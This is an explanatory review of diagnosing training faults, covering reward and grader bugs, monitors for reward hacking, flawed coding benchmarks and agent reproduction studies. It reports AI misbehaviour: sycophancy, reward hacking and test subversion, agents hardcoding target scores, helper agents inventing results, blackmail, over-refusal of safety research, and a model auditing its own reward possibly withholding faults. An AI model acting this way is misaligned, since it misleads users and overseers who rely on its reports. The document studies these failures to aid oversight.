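Sometimes the symptom is an unwanted behaviour in a finished model, and the developer wants to know which training examples taught it. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate this. One common method compares gradients at several checkpoints:

influence of an example = sum of learning rate × (gradient on the example · gradient on the behaviour)

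The dot product is positive if a training step on the example also makes the behaviour more likely. A high total marks the example as a suspect, but proof requires retraining without the suspects, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model produces its own training examples, so removing an early one would change later ones. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) addresses the limits of attribution in this setting.

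There is little published evidence on agents that do this kind of tracing, and the nearest result concerns deliberate misuse. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent that detected 23.1 per cent of harmful fine-tuning jobs from the data set alone, and 56.2 per cent when it could also run code and query the model before and after training, both at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That rate represents one false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models. The agent only had to recognise that a job was harmful, which it could do without identifying the examples responsible.

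## Finding faults in reward functions and graders

A fault in the reward function may not be visible in the training curves, whereas bad data often shows up in the loss. The reward can rise as it does in a healthy run, and someone has to read the model's outputs to see that anything is wrong.

The same is true of graders, which are the test suites, scripts and models that mark an answer right or wrong. Developers use them for both training and evaluation, so a model can learn bad behavior from a faulty grader in training and then score well for it in evaluation.

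### A flipped sign

An early OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), describes the simplest fault of this kind. The researchers were training a language model to write in a positive tone. The reward had two parts: a score r, which was higher for text that people would prefer, and a penalty. The penalty grew with K, the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model had moved from the original model's way of writing. Its purpose was to keep the text natural. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward and also the sign of the penalty. With β as the penalty's weight, the description fits these signs:

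- intended: maximise r − βK
- reward flipped: maximise −(r − βK) = −r + βK
- reward and penalty flipped: maximise −(r + βK) = −r − βK

If only the reward had flipped, the model would have been rewarded for moving away from natural language, and the resulting gibberish would have been hard to miss. Because the penalty flipped too, it still kept the model close to natural language. The model wrote natural text that was as negative as possible, and a fluency check would have found nothing wrong.

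A reward can also flip without a wrong sign or any other bug in the code. Many reward functions are reward models, which learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from.

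### Flattery and goblins

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. Some invented scores show how this can happen:

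| Answer | Main reward | User rating | Total with main reward only | Total with 70% main reward, 30% rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Both rewards have a fault in their weighting rather than a bug in the usual sense, and reading the code line by line would not reveal it.

Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and released it anyway, which it now considers a mistake.

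OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account, published a week after the release, gives only an early assessment that each of several changes may have contributed to the problem. It doesn't mention a training run that left out the new reward and kept everything else the same.

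*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1, and that the cause took months to find. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked the investigators to include them. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's launch, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

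The habit of mentioning goblins grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of it among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Answers given with this personality made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern, but the researchers suspected that something in the training was amplifying it.

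Codex compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out immediately because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half.

This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning rewards playful answers that happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as examples for further training, which strengthens the habit. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and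 gremlins. Further investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone found the cause, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. The company has since removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. OpenAI does not describe a run that differs only in the reward, so the evidence for this cause is strong but does not meet the standard of proof set out in the first section. People noticed the symptom and suspected a cause, and the agent helped with the comparison that confirmed their suspicion.

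Reward models often favour style over substance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests this by isolating one feature of an answer at a time and comparing reward models' preferences with people's. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked. Adding a goblin to each of a few hundred answers and comparing the scores could have exposed the problem with the Nerdy reward before training, but someone would first have had to think of testing for goblins.

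### A fault without a known symptom

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers search it for signs of intent to cheat or deceive. It is poor evidence if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good, so developers try to keep the reward function from scoring it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error let the reward code read the model's chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected tasks involved graphical computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error occurred in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether it significantly affected how Mythos Preview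 reasons. Diagnosis usually starts with a symptom, but here the engineers are looking for the effects of a known fault.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists two other incidents. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, near the end of training. In the older Opus 4, the exposure seems to have happened because it was unclear whether avoiding it was a priority. Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the large error in a few hours. That person could have read 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8 per cent of episodes contain the fault, the chance that none of 100 random ones contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the small Opus 4.6 error at least 99 per cent of the time.

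Redwood Research also suggests a test that an agent could run on every task: change only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and compute the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, it depends on the chain of thought. The test shows this cause directly and without retraining a model, but it requires someone to have written down that the reward must not depend on the chain of thought.

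In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. In part of the training of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models that graded the transcripts could read the chain of thought. OpenAI found this by building an automatic detector and running it on earlier training runs. It also looked for damage to the models' reasoning and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Such a test is good at ruling out a large effect but can easily miss a rare one, because a model that left a worrying intention out of its reasoning once in a thousand cases would hardly change the average.

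### Models that look for reward hacks

A reward hack is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the task. The hack is a symptom, usually of a gap in the grader or the training environment.

In 2025 OpenAI described a language model that monitored a coding agent in training by reading its chain of thought, actions and final output. The agent discovered two hacks that affected nearly all its training environments, and the team noticed both. OpenAI reports that the monitor was very successful and flagged every published example of the agent trying to subvert the tests, though these examples are a small, selected sample. Because the monitor read the chain of thought, accidentally grading that text during training could make the monitor less useful for finding other reward faults.

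Anthropic looks for faults in reward functions and graders both before and during training. Before training, it checks the environments for possible hacks and for tasks whose instructions do not match what the reward function rewards. This check found many problems, but some faulty environments still got into the training of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has not measured how many faults the check misses. During training, a monitoring system examines the episodes. In a test on realistic reward hacks, a key component of this system detected about 90 per cent of them.

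Anthropic counted a hack as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough that it would have rated as a severe issue in training. This is sensible because a hack that earns reward will spread to many episodes, so the monitor need not catch every instance. But the test used only data that Anthropic knew to be bad, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. Suppose that a new hack appears in 1 episode in 1,000 and the monitor wrongly flags 1 harmless episode in 100. In 100,000 episodes, the monitor would correctly flag about 90 of the 100 hacked episodes and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, and someone would have to sort through them before the hack became common. OpenAI's six auditing tasks, described in the section on its experiments, don't measure the false-alarm rate either.

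### Who found the flaws in coding tests

Coding benchmarks use hidden tests as graders. In three 2026 audits of these benchmarks, models did progressively more of the auditing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. *TESTJACK*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses an automatic system to examine both sets and three other benchmarks.

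| Audit | Work by models | Work by people | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Attempted the tasks, which showed where to look | At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks | 82 of the 138 flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro | Flagged 286 of 731 tasks, then investigated each one | A researcher judged the agents' findings; separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task | 200 flawed with agents, 249 according to the engineers |
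| TestJack | Wrote, ran and reviewed new tests | Wrote the original tasks and solutions | 1,545 of 4,487 accepted solutions refuted |

The engineers in the first of these audits found flaws that other engineers had missed in 2024, when three experts reviewed every problem to remove flawed ones. One problem that got through has tests that import a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Choosing tasks this way works well for finding tests that reject correct solutions, but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones, since a model passes those easily.

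Agents and engineers reviewed the same SWE-bench Pro tasks, so their verdicts can be roughly compared. The agents could inspect the project, run the tests and study failed attempts. The engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task was never "not broken", so the automatic filter raised few false alarms. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so it is unknown how many broken tasks the filter missed. The engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken. They differed most over tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common complaint on 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' on 4.1 per cent.

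OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. The best model passes 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so at least a tenth of all tasks must be broken ones that it passes anyway. It may pass them because the tests are too weak, or because it has guessed or memorised a requirement that the description leaves out.

TestJack looks for wrong solutions that a benchmark has passed. For each solution it checks, an agent breaks the task description into separate requirements and writes a test for each one that the solution seems to violate. A test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the suspect solution fails it. A second agent then rejects any test that checks for behaviour the task did not require.

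In one example, the program had to produce compressed data smaller than an earlier version. The agent under test cut bytes off the end until the data was small enough, which left a file that no program could decompress. The file passed because the official test compared only lengths.

Yao and colleagues refuted 34.4 per cent of the accepted solutions. The rate ranged from 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6 per cent on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 accepted solutions. On SWE-bench Pro they refuted 219 solutions. Each task had two attempts, so at least 110 tasks, or 15 per cent of the benchmark, have tests that accept a wrong solution. The share in the engineers' review was lower, at 9.4 per cent, but it leaves out tasks where weak tests were only a secondary complaint. OpenAI's filter may have missed many weak tests, or TestJack may be stricter about what a task requires.

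A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few solutions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4 per cent of the full audit's refutations at about 15 per cent of the cost, but the full audit refuted only 49.2 per cent of the solutions that the cheaper version refuted. Yao and colleagues attribute this disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. If they are right, the number of solutions judged wrong depends a good deal on how a model interprets the task, which is some reason to treat that number with caution.

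Developers who train a model with tests like these reward wrong solutions as well as right ones. Someone who later investigates why the model cuts corners may find nothing wrong in the training code.

### Removing a behaviour without finding its cause

Developers can often stop a bad behaviour without knowing where it came from. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o by restoring the old version. With GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex that suppresses the goblins, but left the model's weights unchanged. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

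Further training changes a model's weights, but it can also miss the cause of a fault. Anthropic found that its model too often refused requests for help with AI safety research, and showed that certain features of a prompt's style triggered the refusals. This effect came from an imbalance between existing sets of training data, which the company corrected without adding any safety research examples. The more obvious remedy, training the model on helpful answers to such requests, would probably have lowered the refusal rate too, but the model might still have refused harmless requests on other subjects written in the same style.

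An agent told to lower a refusal rate could also just add examples until the rate drops. A test that measures only the rate would count this as a success, as with the recovered scores in BuggyMLE.

Anthropic guards against this by keeping its monitors and audits out of training. When one of them reveals a problem, engineers build a separate small test that reproduces it, and they take the training data for the remedy from a third source. If the original monitor then stops detecting the problem, the remedy has probably worked beyond the cases it was made for. This approach is slow, and remedies for blackmail by Claude models acting as agents took several months. Anthropic has not tried to remedy some behaviours, such as whistleblowing, because it has not done enough root-cause analysis.

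### When a model audits its own reward

A model that audits the reward function used to train itself or its successor has a kind of conflict of interest. If a faulty reward has taught it that a shortcut is acceptable, it may not report a grader that accepts the shortcut, even if it has no plan to hide the fault. Redwood Research argues that current AIs mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, so they seem likely to miss faults such as the exposed chains of thought. It adds that they might even try to undermine safety work. Anthropic's risk report includes a model poisoning its successors' training data among the dangers it assesses, and rates the overall risk as very low.

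The review of SWE-bench Pro partly fits the worry, because the agents fell furthest behind the engineers at finding tests that let wrong solutions pass, a kind of fault that benefits a model under test. However, the engineers also tended to list several faults per task where the agents listed one, which may be enough to explain the difference.

An auditor's honesty matters less when other people can check its evidence. Anyone can rerun a TestJack test on the reference solution and the suspect one without trusting the model that wrote the test. OpenAI's researchers could likewise recompute the scores for the goblin answers. At least in TestJack, the auditor, GPT-5.5, also did not simply approve a related model's solutions. On the two SWE-bench sets, it refuted 280 of the 1,556 accepted solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from the same company.

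Others can catch an auditor's false findings by checking its evidence, but when it withholds a fault, they have no evidence to check. Developers can measure these omissions by planting known faults and counting how many the auditor reports, provided it can't tell the planted faults from real ones. They can also use a model from another company, which has not learned from the same reward, or have a person read a random sample of the reward function's inputs.

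## What reproducing published research shows about diagnosis

Reproducing a published result can require much the same work as diagnosing a training failure. Suppose a paper reports 84 per cent accuracy, and an agent following it gets 79. Nothing has crashed, so there is no error message to start from. The agent's code may have a bug, the paper may omit a setting, or a software library may have changed since publication. The gap may also be ordinary run-to-run variance, or the published figure may be wrong.

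Reproduction benchmarks provide indirect evidence about diagnosis because they grade the result, not the search for a cause. An agent can score well because its code never needed debugging, or badly because it ran out of time. Run transcripts are more useful than scores because they help show whether an agent failed to run a program, failed to notice that its result was wrong, or failed to explain why.

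### Running a paper's own code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests agents on 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code and data with a short readme file. The agent then has to install the software, run the code, and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients has the highest median on some measure.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 26.7 per cent on this version. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.6 per cent for the same model. Much of the difference probably comes from the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and returns their results. The older score was obtained with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and the newer one with OpenAI's Codex. On the same tasks, the later GPT-5.4 scored 51.3 per cent with CORE-Agent and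 94.9 per cent with Codex.

The tasks also changed between the two GPT-5 scores. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already in one of the supplied files. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in their corrected set, and several Codex agents solved 38.

Agents can now run this kind of code almost every time, but the test barely measures whether they can explain a gap like the one between 84 and 79 per cent, because it doesn't give them the published figure. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) adds that CORE-Bench is skewed towards projects that are already reproducible, because it takes them from a platform for runnable research code. An agent therefore has little reason to suspect the paper itself. The same paper describes REPRO-BENCH, in which agents rate the reproducibility of a paper's main findings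 from 1 to 4. Some of those papers reproduce poorly, and agents' performance on the benchmark is still low.

### How the runs fail

Nadgir and colleagues examined 390 runs by three models in four scaffolds. The agents failed in 56 of them, and a language model sorted the failures by cause:

| What went wrong | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong quantity or wrong computation | 18 |
| Time ran out during repeated failed fixes | 14 |
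| Agent gave up without an answer | 7 |
| Required software would not install | 6 |
| Agent fell back on reading a plot or searching the web | 5 |
| Time ran out because a program was slow | 3 |
| Rounding or answer format | 3 |

In 30 of the 56 failures, the agent ran out of time, gave up or could not install the software. More time might have helped in the three runs with slow programs. In the 14 runs with repeated failed fixes, the agent ran out of time partly because it had not found the fault.

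In another 23 runs, the agent submitted an answer from a wrong computation or a makeshift substitute. In one of these, GPT-5.4 computed all four scores that a program could produce and reported the wrong one. An agent that checks its work can catch such mistakes. Opus 4.6 read the wrong group from a plot, found that this disagreed with its own calculation, and confirmed the right answer from the data.

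Agents are poor at judging which of their answers need such a check. Nadgir and colleagues asked five Codex agents after each run how confident they were. The agents were right 93 per cent of the time, but their average confidence was 32 per cent, and none was better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They were less confident when more commands had failed during the run, but the number of failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right. The agents seem to have based their confidence on error messages, which don't help with a silent bug.

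A small experiment in the same paper comes closer to real diagnosis, because the participants knew which published result they were trying to match. Five people attempted 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with Codex. Working alone took about twice as long as working with Codex. Codex did all the work in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. In the other six sessions, people stepped in mainly when setting up, running the code, comparing results and investigating discrepancies.

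An automated reading of the logs found 114 obstacles, and the agent at least partly overcame 112 of them. But participants reported only 30 obstacles in their sessions with the agent, and ten of those needed a person. The log count probably includes many trivial obstacles, such as a missing program for reading PDF files. Nobody independently established the correct result for each paper, so the experiment is a better measure of speed and persistence than of whether the explanations were true.

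### Repairing, rewriting and going in circles

The CORE-Bench transcripts contain some good diagnoses. In one task, a PyTorch program crashed while loading data. Its worker processes communicated through a file whose path could be at most 108 bytes long, and the agent's deeply nested working folder made the path longer than that. GPT-5.4 found the cause in two different scaffolds, switched off the worker processes, and finished the task.

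In CORE-Agent, the same model failed this task at an earlier point. The data folder was empty because its links pointed to a nonexistent location. The agent looked up the paper's results on the web instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 also found broken links in the same scaffold, but it replaced them and got the right answer.

Agents that diagnosed a fault and made a targeted fix succeeded in 95.2 per cent of cases, compared with 67.8 per cent for agents that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, so a tendency to rewrite on harder tasks does not explain it. The gap could still overstate the benefit of diagnosis, because agents may rewrite only after failing to find the fault.

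Starting again is sometimes better than repairing failed code. In *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026), GPT-5 wrote machine learning tasks and then debugged its own code. When a task failed, the system randomly either gave GPT-5 the error log and asked for a repair, or asked for new code without the log. This mixture worked better than always repairing, which tended to keep GPT-5 on a flawed design, or always starting again, which lost useful progress.

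The two results are compatible because the original code in CORE-Bench is known to work, so the fault is usually in the set-up and a small fix is enough, while code that a model has just written may be wrong throughout. Even with the mixture, 359 of 914 tasks never became usable. Cai and colleagues accepted the rest once the program finished and returned a finite score, a check that would miss most silent bugs.

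Agents also tried to improve existing machine learning programs. Small Qwen models mostly failed by getting stuck in editing loops, making one ineffective change after another until they reached their limit. An edit that changes nothing is useful evidence if it rules out a suspected cause, but an agent in a loop doesn't use that evidence. After training on recorded runs by GPT-5, the small models mostly escaped the loops, and their most common failure became submitting work in the wrong format.

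GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o also avoided editing loops, but they often finished with a lower score than the program they started with. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a lack of creativity. An undiagnosed bug in the agent's new code would produce the same outcome, and the researchers classified runs by how they ended, so their categories don't identify the cause of a low score.

### Rebuilding a result and improving on it

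PaperBench, published in 2025 by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, tests whether agents can replicate AI papers. The agent writes the code itself from the paper's text, so it may have to decide whether a wrong number comes from its own mistake or from something the paper leaves out. This makes diagnosis harder than it is when running finished code. The total score is also harder to interpret, because it depends on understanding the paper and writing the program as well as on debugging, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes has less to diagnose.

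*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) has 48 tasks, each of which gives an agent a paper, its code and data, and a published score to beat. The code is ordinary research code, and the agent may have to repair the training pipeline before it can improve the score. However, workers first spent 15 to 20 minutes on each candidate project and discarded it if training would not start, which removed many of the faults that produce an error message. The benchmark does not score repairs separately.

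GPT-5 did best, improving on the published score in 49.0 per cent of 12-hour runs with a scaffold that explores several solutions, analyses failures and returns to earlier versions. With a simpler scaffold, it succeeded in 15.6 per cent. Moukpe and colleagues did not test which feature made the difference, so it is unclear whether analysing failures helped. The only other model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4, and both models are more than a year old.

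The better GPT-5 agent used an average of only 3.4 of its 12 hours, so lack of time does not explain most of the failures. The scoring is a bigger problem. Any improvement on the published figure counts as success, but the workers checked only that training started, not what score the unchanged code gives today. If that code now scores two points below the paper, the agent has to gain more than two points to succeed. If the score varies from run to run, an agent could pass by training the same code again with a lucky seed.

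Some agents reported improvements that were not real. In the 12-hour runs with the simpler scaffold, the audit flagged 47.9 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts for violations such as writing the desired score into the code. It flagged none with the other scaffold. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often the audit was wrong.

### Giving agents written experience

Engineers know many common faults from experience, and they can write some of this knowledge down for an agent. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for the further training of language models, giving the agent fixed procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. Without guidance, agents made mistakes such as using the wrong chat template, the format that marks who is speaking in a conversation.

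Its evaluation procedure includes a simple form of diagnosis. The agent must read 15 randomly chosen answers from the new model and summarise the main failures. It then classifies each failure as a fault in the data, in the training, or in the way the test runs or prompts the model. The agent uses the results to plan its next experiment.

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to improve a small model. AutoTrainess raised GPT-5.4's score on the benchmark from 23.2 to 26.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6. In tests on one of the small models, removing the evaluation procedure lowered GPT-5.4's score from 32.6 to 24.0 and raised the share of evaluation commands that failed from 7.6 to 22.8 per cent.

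Yu and colleagues write that the packaged knowledge lets the agent diagnose problems efficiently, but they measured scores and failed commands and did not check whether its diagnoses were right. The evaluation procedure also tells the agent how to run the tests correctly, which could explain much of the gain. Removing only the training procedure lowered the score to 20.2, below the 26.7 the agent scored with no written procedures, so either the procedures depend on one another or scores vary widely between runs. Still, the overall gain is consistent with the MLToolBench result, where tools alone did not help but advice on using them did.

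### Two rejected papers

Original research has no published figure to match. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, GPUs, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

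One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect, without the correct answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, an agent traced the problem to a missing system folder. The only technical problem people had to fix was a bug in the scaffold. But the researchers rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

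Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgement about what makes a good paper, uncreative responses to criticism, reluctance to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and a tendency to lose track of instructions. They don't say which faults involved diagnosis. Two of the reviewers' objections concern the explanation of a failed experiment, but the dense writing, lack of new ideas and excess pages plainly have nothing to do with diagnosis.

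In the paper on tables, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat ordinary methods, and concluded that no such signal could. The experiments might have failed because the idea was wrong, because the agent chose poor signals, or because its tests were too limited. The agent settled on the first explanation without ruling out the others, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent tried do not work, which supports the agent's results but not its conclusion about all such signals.

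While reproducing the paper on personality, the agent failed to train its models to behave harmfully, which it needed to do to test how their traits affect such behaviour. The reviewer, David Africa, largely blamed the small training sets, which the agent or a model had written, because such behaviour is hard to produce in any case. His explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by retraining the models on better data.

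The agents had already received some of these criticisms. One agent's own automatic review included the objection that negative results on six hand-designed statistics did not show that the approach had no advantage. The agents generally responded to such reviews by adding caveats instead of running a stronger experiment, which might have settled the matter. They could have run one, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

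The agents did notice some errors that triggered no warning. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding about tables, the agent rechecked its statistics and found a mistake. The main agents also caught five cases in which their helper agents had invented or misreported results.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and found much the same weaknesses, so these are probably not due only to Opus and its scaffold.

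### What a matching number proves

A high score for running published code is good evidence that an agent can set up an experiment and repair faults that produce error messages. These skills are valuable because an engineer has to reproduce a training failure before she can investigate it. A low score is weaker evidence that an agent lacks them, since GPT-5's score rose from 26.7 to 84.6 per cent without requiring a change to the model's weights.

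Even a perfect match with the published number does not show that the code is correct. Suppose a team trained its model with the gradient accumulation bug from the first section. An agent that runs the team's code with the same library version will reproduce the bug along with the published loss, and get full marks. An agent that rebuilds the experiment from the text and averages the loss correctly will get a different number. If the benchmark rewards only a match, the second agent will score lower even though its calculation is correct.

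A better test would give the agent a published result and a project that doesn't reproduce it, and ask for the cause. Some projects should contain an altered setting or an incompatible library, and in others the published result should be wrong. The grader would score the agent's explanation, whether or not the agent's number matched the paper's.

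## Testing whether a proposed cause is the real one

Anyone who scores explanations needs a way to tell whether they are true, and so does an engineer who receives a diagnosis from an agent or a colleague.

### Five checks

Suppose a text classifier had an average accuracy of 0.842, and after a round of changes to the code it averages 0.830. An agent reports that the new data loader cuts texts off after 256 tokens, where the old one allowed 512. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code, but that does not show that it caused the drop. An engineer can test the diagnosis as follows:

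1. Predict what else should be true if the diagnosis is right. The new version should do worse on texts longer than 256 tokens and about as well as before on shorter ones. A wrong learning rate would probably hurt both, so this check can rule out that rival explanation without any new training.
2. Remove only that fault. The engineer sets the limit back to 512 and trains again. If the accuracy stays at 0.830, the shorter limit alone does not explain the drop. If she also changes the learning rate, she can't tell which change helped.
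3. Put the fault back. If the accuracy falls again, the improvement probably did not come from something else that changed between the runs, such as a library update or a different machine.
4. Repeat both versions with several random seeds, to rule out luck.
5. Look for a second fault. If the average with the limit at 512 is 0.836, the shorter limit explains only half of the drop.

A second fault can also hide the first. If the tokeniser also cuts texts off at 256 tokens, raising the loader's limit changes nothing, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the loader is harmless. She would have to remove both limits at once to see the effect.

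Real investigations often skip some of these checks, as when AMD's engineers fixed the slow restored job with two patches at once.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the accuracy varies between runs of the same code with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the shorter limit really costs 0.006. The usual formula for the number of runs of each version is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the effect to be detected. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, z₁ is 1.96. At this level, a change with no effect will appear to have one in 5 per cent of tests. For 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, z₂ is 0.84. This gives

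n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.004² / 0.006² ≈ 7

The engineer therefore needs about seven runs with the fault and seven without it, or eight or nine of each if she has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. A fault that worsens the metric by 0.003 requires 28 runs of each version, and one that worsens it by 0.002 requires 63.

A single rerun is weak evidence about whether a fix worked. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of 0.004, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.004 × √2, or about 0.0057. If the fault lowers the score by 0.006, the repaired version will still score below the faulty one about 14 per cent of the time. If the fault has no effect, the repaired version will score higher by chance half the time, and at least 0.006 higher about 14 per cent of the time.

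Agents can run many experiments with little effort, which makes lucky results more likely. If an agent tests 20 harmless lines at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one seems to matter is 64 per cent. The agent should confirm any apparent success on new seeds.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the model sped up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, in search of a faster measurement. The model noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a reading of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". That reading was about two standard deviations below normal, and 100 runs of identical code have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one that low.

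### Testing a large run at small scale

Repeating a large training run 14 times to test one line of code is impractical. Fourteen 54-day runs, the length reported for Llama 3 405B, would occupy 16,384 GPUs for more than two years. So engineers have to test most explanations on smaller models or shorter stretches of training.

Measuring something closer to the fault than the final score can also avoid much of the noise. In the Amazon system, one training step was enough to show that certain gradients were eight times too large. Random variation cannot explain an error of that size, so the engineers didn't need many seeds to show that the bug was real. They would still need longer runs to find out how much it harmed the finished model.

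A small test can miss a fault that appears only at scale. The BLOOM bug makes copies of the weights on different GPUs diverge, so it has no effect on a single GPU. The repeated text that caused a loss spike in a large OLMo 2 model did not always cause one in a smaller model. An engineer who tested either explanation only at small scale could have wrongly rejected it.

A small test can also confirm the wrong explanation. If a high learning rate makes a small model's loss spike, then a high learning rate can cause spikes, but the spikes in the large run may have another cause. The size of an effect can also change with scale, so it helps to repeat the test at two or three sizes and see whether the effect grows or shrinks. It is best to check part of the explanation in the large run itself. For BLOOM, comparing the copies of the weights would have required no retraining.

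For a behaviour that comes from training as a whole, even a small test may be hard to design. Anthropic investigated some biased reasoning by Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity incident but could not identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had decreased across its production models and hypothesizes, with some supporting evidence, that updated training environments are responsible. The decrease alone can't show that the environments caused it, because successive models differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to train two versions of one model that differ only in these environments.

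### Explanations that nobody tested

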